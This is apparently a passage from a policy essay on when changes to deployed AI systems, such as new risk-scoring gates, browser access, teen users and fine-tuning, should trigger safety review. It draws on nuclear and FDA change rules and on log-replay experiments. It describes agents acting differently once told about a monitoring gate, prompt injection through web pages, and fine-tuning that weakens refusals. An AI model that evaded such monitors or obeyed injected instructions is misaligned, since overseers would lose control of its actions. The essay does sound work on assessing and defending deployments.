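A broad trigger catches more harmful changes than a narrow one but sends more harmless ones to review. Suppose a company makes 200 deployment changes a year and ten of them have serious problems. A narrow trigger sends 20 changes to review, including two of the ten. A broad trigger sends 100, including nine. If each review costs $20,000 and finds any serious problem, the broad trigger costs an extra $1.6 million and catches seven more problems. The extra reviews are worthwhile if those seven problems would cause an average of more than about $229,000 of harm each.

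Needless reviews can also discourage improvements. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, operators used to request licence amendments for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant, and they withdrew some beneficial changes after learning that these would need an amendment. The institute represents the companies that had to make these requests, but the NRC also concluded that the old wording was too strict.

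Some changes escape review because nobody proposes them. When a nuclear plant no longer matches its safety report and nobody has evaluated the difference, the NRC calls this a "de facto" change. It's too late for the operator to get approval in advance, so it has to resolve the mismatch afterwards. AI systems can also drift from what was assessed, as their memories grow and users find new purposes for them. A company could catch some of this drift by regularly comparing the live system with the last full assessment.

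Temporary changes need a time limit too. Under the industry's guidelines, an operator evaluates a temporary maintenance change like a permanent one if it expects the change to last more than 90 days while the plant is running. An AI company could set a much shorter limit for a monitor that its engineers have switched off.

Any threshold for review gives teams a reason to describe one large change as several small ones. A company could let its assistant read web pages, then log in to accounts, then fill in forms and finally make payments, and call each step minor. If reviewers compare each step with the last fully assessed configuration, in this case plain chat, they will treat the final step as a move from plain chat to payments. A partial reassessment adds evidence but shouldn't become the new baseline, or the company could still expand the system gradually without another full assessment.

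Combining changes can also hide problems. The NRC worried that if an operator evaluated several changes together, the benefits of some could offset the drawbacks of others and the whole set would go ahead without approval. A company that adds a browser and a new injection filter should therefore test the browser both with and without the filter.

### What existing logs can settle

A company may be able to answer some questions from its logs without new tests. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out when logs are enough to predict the effect of changing an AI agent. Their main example is an agent with a monitor that scores each action for risk. A gate then uses the score to allow the action, stop the task, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else.

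To assess a new gate, the company replays each logged task, called an episode, and applies the new gate to the recorded scores. Suppose an episode has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old gate allowed them all, and the new one blocks anything above 0.94. The replay matches the log for two actions and departs from it at the third. Across many episodes, there are three possible results:

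- **The new gate never acts differently.** The log already contains the outcome.
- **The new gate stops the task.** The log covers everything up to that point, and the company decides in advance how to count an unfinished task.
- **The new gate refuses an action and the agent continues.** The log can't show what the agent would do next, so the company needs similar logged cases, a new run or a range of possible outcomes.

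This method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't react to the change in advance. If a provider updates the model without changing its name, the old log may no longer apply. An agent that knows about the gate may also behave differently. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, 181 of 400 episodes ended early, more than the replay had predicted.

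The main experiment used a log of 7,200 episodes from a sandbox, an isolated computer. Harm meant breaking a stated policy. Zhao and colleagues considered two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. They would approve a gate only if they were 95% confident that harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes, and equally confident that the agent succeeded in at least 37%.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
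|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would block an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with reruns of the blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Decision with reruns, and in live tests | Reject | Approve |

The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring action, so they could restart each blocked episode from that point. The reruns led to the right decision on both gates and used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to do the same. The researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards, and the comparison leaves out the calls used to produce the log. A company with a running product will usually have a log already, but it may not have saved the states it needs for reruns.

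If the researchers had used a simpler calculation that treated every refusal as the end of the task, they would have estimated a harm rate of 24.45% and wrongly approved Gate 1.

What a log records can matter more than how many episodes it covers. Zhao and colleagues used 300 episodes, with harm recorded at each step, to show that one stopping gate would keep the harm rate to at most 6.4%. Without the timing, they could only show a limit of 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether harm came before or after the stop. More episodes without the timing would not have supplied this information.

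When a company runs new tests, it should also give the agent the kind of files and memory it will have in use, because the starting state can change the results. In another test, one agent took over a workspace from another. The second agent's harm rate was 11.5% in the live handover and about 11.8% when researchers restarted from the saved handover state, but 17.8% when they started from a clean workspace.

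These results suggest that logs are least informative about new permissions, although this is an inference that Zhao and colleagues did not test directly. If an assistant has never been able to make payments, its logs cannot show how it would use that ability. The closest support in the paper is the case of relaxing a strict gate, whose effects cannot be determined from the strict gate's log alone. Old logs can still help a company estimate how often people would use a new permission, since users may already be asking for it.

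The experiments tested only two fairly small models from one family, in a coding sandbox and a simulated airline booking service. The agents were not trying to evade oversight.

### Four changes to one chat assistant

Suppose a company has fully assessed a text-only chat assistant for adults, running on a model it hosts itself. It tested the model with strong scaffolds, a browser and search, but did not test fine-tuned versions. The model scored well below the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company is now considering four changes, each on its own.

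| Change | Level of review | Test again | Keep from the old assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only web search | Light tests | Hostile web pages, leaks through searches, safeguards when results are present | Dangerous-capability results |
| A browser with logged-in accounts | Partial reassessment | Prompt injection, unauthorised actions, confirmations, monitoring | Dangerous-capability results |
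| Opening to ages 13 to 17 | Partial reassessment | Self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, age detection | Dangerous-capability and security results |
| Fine-tuning access | Full reassessment | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards after fine-tuning | Results for the original model, as a comparison |

**Read-only web search** exposes the model to text the user didn't write. A hostile page can make the assistant give a bad answer but can't make it delete or buy anything. Search queries can also carry private details out of the conversation. Testers should plant instructions on web pages and check whether the assistant follows them or puts private details in its searches. They should also check that a crisis message still appears when the conversation contains search results, given how ChatGPT Health's banner failed. If the tests go well, the company can launch the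 feature and monitor outgoing searches.

The company would need a partial reassessment if it had relied on keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model and had never tested it with search, which could supply that knowledge.

**A browser with logged-in accounts** meets several of the nuclear criteria. A prompt injection can do more harm, and an unauthorised payment is a new type of failure for a system that previously could only write text. The old logs contain no clicks or purchases, so the company has to run new tests. These should include attackers who adapt and retry, and long tasks in which the user's permissions change. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, testers would need about 300 independent attacks, all of which fail. They also need to check whether a monitor built for text can recognise harmful clicks and form entries.

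If the results are good, the company could begin with 1,000 users, block banking sites and require approval for every purchase or deletion. Removing any of these limits would be another change to review, and reviewers would still compare the resulting system with the original chat assistant.

**Opening to ages 13 to 17** doesn't change the software, so a rule that covered only new tools would miss it. The FDA's question about new patient populations would catch it. So would the nuclear criterion on consequences, because the same bad answer can do more harm to a 14-year-old than to an adult. The company needs separate results for teenagers, based partly on conversations that clinicians helped write. It also has to measure how often age detection mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers. A small trial would probably miss the rarest and most serious failures, so the company should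 keep measuring results by age group after launch.

Logs from the adult product may also show that many teenagers already use the assistant despite the age limit. That would be a de facto change in use, and deciding not to open the product to teenagers wouldn't undo it. The company would have to enforce the limit better or protect the teenagers already using it.

**Fine-tuning access** puts nearly every claim about the model in doubt, because customers will use weights that nobody has tested. Old logs may help very little. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model in their experiments, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, while the original reproduced all 99 under the same conditions. A lightly fine-tuned model may behave more like the original than a new release does, but the company can't assume this.

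Before the company offers fine-tuning access, testers should fine-tune the model on harmful data to find out what a determined customer could achieve. They should also fine-tune it on ordinary business data to check whether that accidentally weakens its refusals. They should test any filter that screens customers' training data as well. If the original assessment already covered harmful fine-tuning, the company could keep those capability results and do a partial reassessment of the safeguards.

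Nobody could fully reassess every customer's version. The company could instead use one full reassessment to set limits on the data, the method and the amount of training, then run light automatic tests on each version within those limits. This would resemble the FDA's predetermined change control plans. If a customer wanted to exceed the training limit or connect a fine-tuned version to a browser, the company would have to review that as a new change.
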